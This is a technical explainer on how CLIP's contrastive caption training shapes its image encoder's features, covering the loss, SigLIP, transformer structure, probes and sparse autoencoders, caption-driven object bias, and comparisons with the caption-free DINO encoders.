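# How language supervision shapes the visual features of CLIP, and why those features are hard to interpret

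## How CLIP is trained and how its features are studied

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training a model to relate images to text. The name also refers to the models that OpenAI trained this way and began releasing in January 2021. Most earlier image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. CLIP needs no such list because it learns from captions that already accompany images on the web. One half of a CLIP model, the image encoder, is now a common component of systems that answer questions about images, and what those systems can report about an image depends on what the encoder captures.

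An encoder is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions that turns one list of numbers into another. The image encoder's input list holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The constants in the sequence are called parameters, and they start out random. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error of the output as a single number (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers call a list of numbers a vector and describe it by its length and direction, because it also marks a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

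### Matching images with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the web for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI never released the collection, so outsiders cannot check its captions.

CLIP's developers first tried training a network to predict an image's caption. It learned slowly because the exact wording of a caption is hard to guess, even when its content is obvious. Matching several images with their captions is an easier task. Switching from predicting a caption's words to matching made learning about four times as efficient, measured by how fast accuracy rose on a standard classification test.

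Matching requires two networks. The image encoder turns an image into one vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into another vector of the same length. These final vectors are the embeddings, and the space in which they meet is the shared space. In OpenAI's most used versions it has 512 or 768 dimensions. The measure of agreement between an image embedding $\mathbf{x}$ and a text embedding $\mathbf{y}$ is their cosine similarity,

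$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|},$$

where the dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part in it.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs; Radford and colleagues used $N=32{,}768$. Each batch gives an $N\times N$ table of similarities $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$, with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss is

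$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss is called a symmetric contrastive loss because it treats both directions alike. Contrastive training raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the model's weights. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01, since lower values made training unstable.

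Temperature determines how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose one row of a batch compares an image with three captions, and the similarity is 0.30 for its own caption and 0.20 for each of the other two. At a temperature of 0.07, the scores $s/\tau$ are 4.29, 2.86 and 2.86, their exponentials are about 72.7, 17.4 and 17.4, and the right caption gets a probability of 72.7/107.5, or about 0.68. At 0.01, the scores are 30, 20 and 20, and the probability exceeds 0.999. The row then contributes almost nothing to the loss, so it does little to raise the similarity above 0.30.

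Similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80 would have given the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every score in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The loss therefore rewards a matching pair for being more similar than the mismatched pairs, even if its own similarity is low. A caption and its image can remain far apart, which allows a modality gap, where image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space.

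The probability of a match also depends on batch size. With 32,767 wrong captions at a similarity of 0.20, a match at 0.30 gets a probability of only 0.40, even at the lowest temperature. Doubling the match's lead from 0.10 to 0.20 brings the probability back above 0.999. So the encoders must separate each pair from tens of thousands of wrong captions, but the margin can be small, and they can use any property of the image that helps tell the captions apart.

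Many newer encoders use SigLIP, a variant of CLIP introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023). SigLIP treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no classification. It multiplies the pair's similarity by a learned scale, adds a learned bias, and applies the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ to the result $z$ to get the probability that the image and caption match. This probability does not depend on the other pairs in the batch, and the model compares each similarity with a learned threshold instead of with the similarities of other captions. In the paper's experiments, the sigmoid loss did clearly better than CLIP's original loss with batches under about 16,000, and the difference shrank as batches grew. SigLIP models still have a modality gap, according to *BiCLIP* (2026).

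### Classification without labelled examples

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories that nobody specified during training, without needing labelled examples. This is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each category name into a template to make a phrase such as "a photo of a Chihuahua". The text encoder embeds each phrase, the image encoder embeds the image, and the model predicts the category whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

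The template is used because web captions are seldom a single word and because a name alone can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs. This is about as accurate as ResNet-50, a network trained on all of them. The result is strong evidence that the embeddings contain a good deal of information about what an image shows, but weaker evidence about how they encode it, since the test only measures which of 1,000 phrases is closest to the image.

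### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI trained eight image encoders of two designs, and most later work has used the vision transformer design. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the transformer's parts in a form useful for interpretation.

The encoder first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. In ViT-L/14, each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The encoder also uses a class token, a vector that corresponds to no part of the image. It starts with the same learned value for every input and collects information from the patches as it passes through the network. The embedding comes from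 its final state. The original SigLIP encoders have no class token, as *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) points out, and instead pool the patch tokens into one vector. Interpretation methods that read the class token therefore need changes before they work on SigLIP.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (24 in ViT-L/14), each with two blocks. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens using several attention heads in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights that sum to 1 across all tokens, transforms every token vector with the head's own matrix, and outputs the weighted sum of the transformed vectors. One head might draw mainly on patches containing a face while another draws on the background. The second block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear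 function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither block replaces the vectors it receives. It adds its output to them. If $Z^{l}$ stands for all the token vectors after layer $l$, then

$$\hat{Z}^{l}=\text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})+\hat{Z}^{l},$$

with MSA for the multi-head attention block. (Both formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The running total is the residual stream. After the last of the $L$ layers, a matrix $P$ maps the class token into the shared space. Since every block has only ever added to the total, the embedding is a plain sum:

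$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{\text{cls}}.$$

An attention block's output is a sum over heads and tokens, so each attention term can be split further into what each head contributed from each patch. Each piece is a vector in the shared space, where researchers can compare it with text embeddings. The sum covers only direct contributions. An early layer can also affect the result by changing what later layers receive, but its own term doesn't include that effect.

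The older design, the ResNet, is a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over its input and produces grids of values that record where each filter matched. CLIP's version ends with attention pooling, a single attention layer that condenses the last grid into one vector. Some of the best-known work on CLIP's individual neurons used ResNet models, so findings about CLIP do not all come from the same architecture.

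### Where CLIP-type encoders are in use

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They usually join an image encoder to a language model through a small network that converts the encoder's patch vectors into the kind of input the language model receives for words. Most of the recent models described here use SigLIP 2 as the image encoder. This successor to SigLIP processed 40 billion image-text examples during training and adds captioning and image-only objectives to the sigmoid loss.

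Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the published SigLIP 2 encoder and trains it further, first alone and then together with the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-VL also passes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the language model. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) pairs SigLIP 2 with language models of three sizes. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) describes an IBM model for document pages that takes a SigLIP 2 encoder from another IBM model and discards the part that pools the patches into one embedding.

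*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, introduces a new encoder trained in two stages. The encoder first learned to predict how two existing encoders, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, represent hidden parts of images. SigLIP 2 was used for meaning, and DINOv3, which was trained without captions, for texture. The new encoder was then trained with the SigLIP loss on 8 billion Chinese and English image-text pairs.

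CLIP-type encoders are widespread, but Google's Gemma models show that they are not indispensable. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 uses a frozen SigLIP encoder of 400 million parameters. Four of the five models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also have frozen vision transformers, but the 12-billion-parameter model has no image encoder. Instead, a single matrix of 35 million parameters maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. On MMMU Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, this model scores 69.1, against 76.9 for the 31-billion-parameter model with an encoder. Because the two models differ so much in size, the gap reveals little about how much the encoder helps.

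Contrastive training acts directly on CLIP's final embedding, whereas vision-language models built on CLIP mostly use the patch vectors, and several of them retrain the encoder. A finding about CLIP's embedding is therefore only a reasonable first guess about the features inside such a model and needs to be checked there.

### Neurons, features and the tools for reading them

When an image passes through the encoder, each layer produces vectors of values called activations. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many images through the network, pick those on which its value is highest, and look for what they have in common. Sometimes they share a concept, meaning anything a person could name in an image, such as an object, a colour, a place or a mood. Often they fall into unrelated groups. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts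 is called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation vectors have dimensions.

A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that track some property of the input. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. A neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along a single axis. If "striped" corresponds to 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another, the combination gives a cleaner reading than either neuron alone.

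A linear probe tests for a feature the researcher has already chosen. The researcher freezes the encoder, records its activations on labelled images (striped or not, for example), and trains a linear classifier on them to find the direction that best separates the two groups. Zero-shot classification also uses a linear classifier, but its directions come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images. Radford and colleagues preferred probes to fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network, because fine-tuning can repair a poor representation and so hide its flaws, while a linear classifier has little ability to do this.

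A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read the information from the features. It doesn't show that the model uses that information or that the information is useful to a larger system. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 image encoders with three small language models. They trained all 210 combinations with the same recipe, keeping the encoder frozen, and averaged each combination's scores on 11 benchmarks. The rank correlation between the encoders' linear-probe results and those averages was only 0.48 to 0.59, depending on the language model.

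Probes can only find what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels and proposes features by itself. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard form. An activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries becomes a longer vector $f(\mathbf{x})$ with $n$ entries, from which the SAE then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

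$$f(\mathbf{x})=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(\mathbf{x})+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are the SAE's parameters, and training chooses them to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f(\mathbf{x})).$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once; during training, $\mathcal{S}$ is the sum of the entries of $f(\mathbf{x})$, none of which can be negative. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A low $\lambda$ gives accurate reconstructions but leaves too many active features to read, and raising it reduces the number of active features but loses detail, so no value is correct in any absolute sense.

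Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, and the matching entry of $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of that direction the SAE found. For CLIP, Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch vectors from ViT-B/16. These vectors have 768 entries, so the SAE has 32 directions for every dimension. As with neurons, a person or another model has to name each feature by looking at the patches that activate it most. The loss has no term for matching concepts, so the hope that the directions will match them rests on the assumption that CLIP's image encoder builds its activations from a few parts at a time.

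An SAE also permits experiments. Stevens and colleagues change one entry of $f(\mathbf{x})$, for instance setting a supposed "blue feathers" feature to zero, and rebuild the activation from the altered list $f'$. They then add back the original reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The edited activation works out as

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+W_{\text{dec}}\,(f'-f(\mathbf{x})),$$

so the vector moves along the chosen direction and stays the same in every other respect, including whatever the SAE had failed to capture. If a bird classifier working from the edited activations now names a different species, the direction had a causal part in the original answer, which a probe alone could not have established.

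## How captions decide what the image encoder keeps

A photograph of a black dog on a beach records the dog's breed and posture, the light, the tide and the number of people in the background, but its caption may be just "our dog by the sea". Images hold much more information than their captions, a difference that Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. The contrastive loss depends on an image embedding only through its similarity to caption embeddings, so encoding a property of the image can lower the loss only if it helps to predict what the caption contains.

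### What people leave out

The omissions in captions follow patterns, which Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* using the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than the listener needs. Someone who posts a picture of a cat and a dog writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat to the left of a dog" would suggest that their positions matter. People write "a group of cats" instead of "six cats" because counting takes more effort and readers rarely want to know the number. They also rarely mention things that a picture doesn't contain.

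To check these predictions, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, for keywords such as "right of". They then read 100 matches for each type of language to estimate how many described something visible in the image ("right of way" does not). They estimated that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% contain a negation, 0.2% place the scene before or after some event, and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

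People can easily put negations and before-or-after relations into words, but they rarely do so in captions unless asked. In a controlled study, people captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, only 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 a before-or-after relation. When the instructions asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. When asked only for longer captions, people wrote more of what they already tended to mention.

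### The best embedding for an unknown caption

The image encoder receives only pixels, so its output for the beach photograph is the same whether the caption is "dog", "black dog" or "dog on a beach", even though these captions have different text embeddings. One vector therefore has to match every caption the image might have had. The vector with the highest average similarity to their embeddings gives most weight to what nearly all the captions mention and little to rarer details.

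A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose that every object and every colour has its own direction in the shared space, all at right angles to one another. The caption always names the object. With probability $q$ it also names the colour, in which case the text embedding gives both words equal weight. If $\mathbf{o}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the unit vectors for the object and its colour, the text embedding is $\mathbf{o}$ with probability $1-q$ and $(\mathbf{o}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ with probability $q$. Its average is

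$$\bar{\mathbf{y}}=\left(1-q+\frac{q}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\mathbf{o}+\frac{q}{\sqrt{2}}\,\mathbf{c}.$$

The unit image vector with the highest expected similarity points along this average. At $q=0.2$ the average is $0.94\,\mathbf{o}+0.14\,\mathbf{c}$, and rescaling it to length 1 gives the object a weight of about 0.99 and the colour about 0.15. At $q=0.9$ the weights are 0.76 and 0.65.

At $q=0.2$, the lopsided image vector has an average similarity of 0.95 to the captions. A vector with equal weights for object and colour averages only 0.77, because it matches a fifth of the captions perfectly but has a similarity of just 0.71 to the rest. The lopsided vector can't reach 1 because no single vector matches two different captions perfectly. This limit on similarity also contributes to the modality gap.

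The calculation covers only the alignment term, the part of the loss that rewards similarity between an image and its own caption. The full loss also rewards separation from the other captions in the batch. When a batch contains many dogs, colour helps to tell their captions apart, so training probably gives colour more weight than this calculation does. The text encoder can also adapt, for example by giving colour words less weight. The example indicates the direction of the effect, but its numbers are not estimates for CLIP.

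Schrodi and colleagues make the same argument about real encoders. When the caption is uncertain, an encoder does best by emphasising the factors most likely to appear in it and representing the rest at a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions. They call the result caption presence bias. People nearly always name the main object but mention only a few of its attributes, so the bias in CLIP should favour objects.

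### Measuring the bias towards objects

Earlier researchers had inferred an object bias from CLIP's lower accuracy on attributes. But recognising attributes may simply be a harder task. Schrodi and colleagues therefore measure the bias in the embeddings themselves, with a quantity called Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD):

$$\text{MOAD}_{\text{img}}=\frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(\text{sim}^{+}_{o}-\text{sim}^{-}_{o}\right)-\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(\text{sim}^{+}_{a}-\text{sim}^{-}_{a}\right).$$

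Here $O$ is a set of objects and $A$ a set of attributes. For an object $o$, $\text{sim}^{+}_{o}$ is the mean cosine similarity between two images that show it, and $\text{sim}^{-}_{o}$ is the mean similarity between an image that shows it and one that doesn't. The attribute terms are defined the same way. MOAD is positive if sharing an object raises the similarity between images more than sharing an attribute does, and negative if the reverse is true. A text version uses caption embeddings.

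In the example with objects and colours, MOAD is half the difference between the squared weights if colour is independent of the object. It is about 0.48 when 20% of captions name the colour, 0.07 when 90% do, and 0 when all do.

Attribute words outnumber object words in LAION-2B, so a higher frequency of object words cannot explain CLIP's bias toward objects. Attribute words are more common overall because a few of them apply to all kinds of images. "Black" appears in captions of shoes, cars and dogs, but the caption of any particular black dog is more likely to contain "dog" than "black". On Schrodi and colleagues' account, the probability of a word given the image, $p(\text{word}\mid\text{image})$, matters much more than its overall frequency, $p(\text{word})$.

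They tested this on synthetic data, where they controlled what each caption contained. Each image shows a handwritten digit with a particular line thickness, size and colour, with or without swelling and fractures. A full caption is a string such as "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue", with the words in random order. They trained five small CLIP models from scratch, each with a different factor that appeared in all its captions alongside one other factor drawn at random. Each model was biased towards the factor that was always in its captions. When that factor was colour, the embeddings grouped images by colour more strongly than by digit.

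A further experiment separates the two kinds of frequency. The digit appears in every caption, and the other factors appear increasingly often from condition A to D. In condition A, every word in the vocabulary is equally common. In the other three, the average attribute word is more common than the average digit word. The percentages below are the share of captions that name each factor, and the MOAD ranges cover models with three embedding sizes.

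| Condition | Digit | Thickness | Swelling, fractures, size (each) | Colour | MOAD (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 20% | 70% | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| B | 100% | 53% | 47% | 80% | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| C | 100% | 77% | 73% | 90% | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The bias towards digits persists even where attribute words are more common. It mostly shrinks as captions become more complete, but it remains in condition D, where captions leave nothing out and there would be no bias if it depended only on whether captions mention a feature. A plausible cause is that the digit has ten possible values and size only two, so the digit does more to distinguish a caption from the others in the batch.

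The bias is stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as information imbalance predicts. Almost everything in a caption is also in the image, so the text encoder can represent all of it with little risk of a mismatch. But a caption mentions only some of what is in the image, so the image encoder has to favor the details that captions are likely to mention.

Schrodi and colleagues also measured MOAD in 98 pretrained models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. Most were biased towards objects, though those trained on more than 140 million pairs tended to be less so. Models with less object bias were not clearly better at recognising attributes. Accuracy on objects and attributes rose together, which suggests that a model's general quality matters more than its balance between objects and attributes.

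The example with objects and colours suggests why a bias need not hurt accuracy. At $q=0.2$ the colour has a weight of 0.15, but a black object is still more similar to "black" than to any other colour word, because its similarity to the others is zero. The small weight reduces the margin without changing the ranking. In a real encoder, directions overlap and other properties add noise, so a small margin could cause mistakes.

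### A proof for an idealised encoder

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu et al., 2025) proves a sharper result for an idealised case in which every caption follows the same rule about what to include. In its model, each image is generated from semantic variables $\mathbf{s}$, such as shape, size and colour, and image-specific variables, such as camera noise. The function that generates the image is smooth and invertible, so the image retains all the information in $\mathbf{s}$.

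A caption can differ from its image in two ways. Under selection bias, every caption leaves out certain variables. Under perturbation bias, captions sometimes give a random value for a variable they mention. Suppose captions mention shape and colour but never size, and sometimes get the colour wrong, such as by calling a black cat red. Shape is then the only variable that the captions always report correctly. Let $\mathbf{s}_R$ be the variables that captions always include and never get wrong, and let $n$ be the number of these variables.

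CLIP's loss is hard to analyse directly, so Cai and colleagues use a simpler substitute,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|-\frac{H(\mathbf{x})+H(\mathbf{y})}{2},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the embeddings of an image and its caption. The first term is the average distance between the two. $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the embeddings spread evenly over the available space. It takes over the job that mismatched pairs do in the contrastive loss.

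The theorem applies to encoders that output exactly $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 and reach the lowest possible value of this loss. For these encoders, the image embedding is a function of $\mathbf{s}_R$ alone, $\mathbf{x}=h(\mathbf{s}_R)$. The function $h$ is locally invertible around almost every value, so small changes in $\mathbf{s}_R$, the variables that captions always report correctly, can be recovered from the embedding.

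Roughly, the argument is that the embeddings of an image and its caption must be identical at the minimum of the loss. Changing the size of the cat changes the image but not the caption, so the text embedding stays the same and the image embedding cannot depend on size. A random error in the colour word changes the caption but not the image, so the text embedding cannot depend on that word, and the image embedding therefore cannot depend on colour. The entropy term forces the embeddings to fill the whole space, which they can do only by varying with all $n$ of the remaining variables.

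Recovery is only local, so two widely separated values of $\mathbf{s}_R$ may have the same embedding. Cai and colleagues construct an example of this. An earlier version of their paper claimed global recovery.

The proof allows any pattern of dependence among the semantic variables, which is more general than much previous work. Its other assumptions are strict. The variables must be continuous, the encoders must be flexible enough to reach the exact minimum, and the embedding must have exactly the right number of dimensions. The proof also uses a substitute for CLIP's loss, and the two may not have the same minimum. The theorem treats all random errors alike, however rare they are. If captions randomly get the colour wrong one time in a thousand, an encoder at the exact minimum ignores colour entirely, but a real encoder would surely keep such a reliable cue. The theorem also covers only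 variables that captions always include or always omit, while web captions omit things irregularly. Cai and colleagues leave random omission to future work.

Experiments with practical contrastive losses give results close to what the theory predicts when the variables are independent. In a simulation with ten semantic variables, a small network could recover the captioned variables from the image embedding almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. The researchers then used a dataset of 460,800 photographs of objects in controlled settings, in which colour, shape, size, camera height and background vary independently, and generated captions that named between one and five of these factors. Probes on the image embeddings recovered the named factors well, but did poorly on omitted factors and on factors whose words the researchers replaced with randomly drawn values 90% of the time.

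Leaving information out of captions can be useful. In the simulation, Cai and colleagues trained a classifier on the embeddings and then changed the distribution of two semantic variables. The classifier performed better after the change when the captions had left out an appropriate set of variables, because the embedding then depended less on the ones that shifted. A general-purpose encoder needs captions with wide coverage, but for a narrower task, deliberately omitting an unstable property from the captions may make the encoder more robust.

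### Caption statistics and pretrained models

The evidence is weaker for models trained on web captions because nobody controlled what the captions said. Kamath and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, by having it choose the right caption for an image. The ViT-L/14 version scored 28.4% on spatial relations (chance is 25%) and 52.0% on before-or-after relations (chance is 50%). It did much better on counting, at 64.1% (chance is 11.1%). Counting is also the most frequent of these skills in captions, but the test images originally came from LAION, which may have helped.

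Across 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to two billion image-text pairs, accuracy on spatial and before-or-after relations did not improve with more computation, while counting improved slowly. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' analysis, in which adding more pairs of the same kind does not change the best possible encoder.

Cai and colleagues looked at a wider range of 146 concepts in 15 groups, with up to 200 images each. Colour terms appear in an average of 2.16% of captions in LAION-400M and object terms in 1.63%, but terms for photo editing, such as "sepia", appear in only 0.0118%. OpenCLIP's zero-shot classification was generally better for the groups that captions mention often. However, these percentages are shares of all captions, while caption presence bias depends on how often captions mention a concept when it is in the image. A rarely mentioned concept may just be rare.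 The groups also differ in difficulty, because concepts such as "thoughtful" are harder to see in an image than concepts such as "giraffe".

Both studies are also limited as evidence about the image encoder, because a zero-shot test uses the text encoder too, and either one can cause a failure. On negation, ViT-L/14 scored 12.3%, about half what guessing would score. The model tends to ignore the word "not", so it matches a picture of a brown dog to "a photo of a dog that is not brown". It can make that mistake only if the image embedding contains the colour.

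### Information that survives without captions

An encoder can carry information about a property that captions never mention when that property correlates with one they do mention. Cai and colleagues trained encoders on rendered scenes in which an object's colour depended partly on its position. When captions named the shape and horizontal position but never the colour, probes could still partly predict the colour from the image embedding. In the simulation with dependent variables, linear decoders explained 57% to 67% of the variance in variables that captions omitted or perturbed, compared with at most 1% when the variables were independent. This is consistent with the theorem, because an embedding that depends only on position still contains whatever information position carries about colour. Removing a sensitive attribute from captions therefore may not prevent people from inferring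 it from the embeddings.

CLIP may also keep an uncaptioned property because its loss does not penalize doing so. Suppose each image embedding gives a weight of $w$ to a direction at right angles to all text embeddings. Every image-text similarity is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-w^2}$, which is 0.995 for a weight of 0.1. Lowering the temperature by the same factor restores the original loss, unless the temperature is already at its minimum. CLIP learns its temperature, and its embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. In their experiments with images, Cai and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1 and used embeddings with only a few dimensions, so their encoders had less freedom to keep extra information.

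Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether encoders retain image properties that captions rarely describe. They applied different levels of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing to images, then trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings of 47 encoders to identify the processing. For some CLIP-type models, the probes exceeded 80% accuracy on all three tasks, choosing among six levels of compression and three each of sharpening and resizing. Probes could also identify the camera's manufacturer better than chance. The researchers masked the central 95% of each image to keep the probes from relying on the photograph's subject, and all CLIP-type models still exceeded 20% accuracy among nine manufacturers, where guessing gives 11%.

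Because of these traces, similarity in the embedding space reflects the camera as well as the subject. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for its partner. A model could score nearly perfectly when the other candidate images came from a different type of camera than the query, but below 85% when they came from the same type.

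CLIP-type models generally kept more information about image processing and cameras than the other encoders tested. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because they were trained without strong augmentation, which randomly crops, recolours or blurs training images so that the encoder learns to ignore such changes. When they trained a CLIP-type model with augmentation, its embeddings contained less of this information, though they do not claim to have found the full cause. Some of these traces may help CLIP match images to captions, since product photographs and holiday snapshots probably differ in both compression and captions. Probes also recover other structure from CLIP that captions don't describe, including some related to objects and their attributes.

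The patch vectors can also contain information that is not accessible through the final embedding. LLaVA-1.5 is a vision-language model that takes a CLIP encoder's patch vectors as its image input. On Kamath and colleagues' spatial test, its 13-billion-parameter version scored 61.7%, while no OpenCLIP model exceeded 30.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 37.6%, so the language model needs some capacity to use the information in the patch vectors.

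When the image encoder turns patches into an embedding, it can lose things a caption would mention. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, found that concepts belonging to off-centre objects tend to vanish from the final embedding of CLIP-type models. They trace the loss mainly to pooling, which combines the patch vectors into one. Redirecting the model's attention towards the edges of the image reduces the problem without retraining.

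## Language or data: comparisons with encoders trained without captions

CLIP differs from older image encoders in its training images as well as its use of captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million web images, going through them 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion images counting repeats. Researchers usually compare CLIP with DINO, which learns from images alone. The original DINO went through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs 300 times, for a total of 384 million. When CLIP does better than DINO, the cause may be the captions or the larger and more varied set of images.

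DINO makes several altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. Training moves one network's output for one copy towards a second network's output for another copy. The second network's parameters are a running average of the first's, and extra steps stop both networks from giving the same output for every image. The later versions, DINOv2 and DINOv3, use more images and larger networks.

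### Ten million images, with and without captions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP model and a DINO model on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. Both image encoders were ViT-B/16 transformers trained for 20 epochs. Only CLIP's training used the captions. The researchers then trained linear probes on the frozen encoders, and did the same for the published versions of CLIP and DINO. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

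| Test | Published CLIP | Published DINO | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday categories) | 93.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB birds | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The published CLIP leads the published DINO by 3.4 points on ImageNet, but the lead disappears when both are trained on the same data, so captions probably did not cause it. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's make and model, CLIP leads by about 20 points in both comparisons. On birds, its lead grows from 3.9 points to 9.3 when the training data are the same. Training on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird categories, probably helped the published DINO.

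Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions between similar categories. Flowers is an exception, with the matched DINO 2 points ahead. One possible explanation is that captions name a car's model more often than a flower's species. Counting these names in DataComp's captions would test this. Flowers also differ in colour and shape, which an encoder can learn from images alone.

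Captions may also change which parts of an image an encoder relies on. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained encoders on the CUB bird dataset either to generate captions or to predict the species, then trained both groups to classify species. The encoders first trained on captions relied more on the annotated parts of the bird and less on the background. The experiment compared captions with class labels and didn't use contrastive training, so it is only indirect evidence about CLIP.

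Liu and colleagues put each of their two encoders into the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 and tested both versions on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. On questions that require reading text in the image, the version with CLIP scored 47.5% and the version with DINO 40.0%. The two scored within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. With a newer language model, Qwen2-7B, the gap in reading shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8, but the gap on general questions grew to 3.9. The measured difference between the encoders therefore depends partly on the language model that uses them.

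The form of the language supervision mattered less. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average score from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model as the text encoder gave 40.5%.

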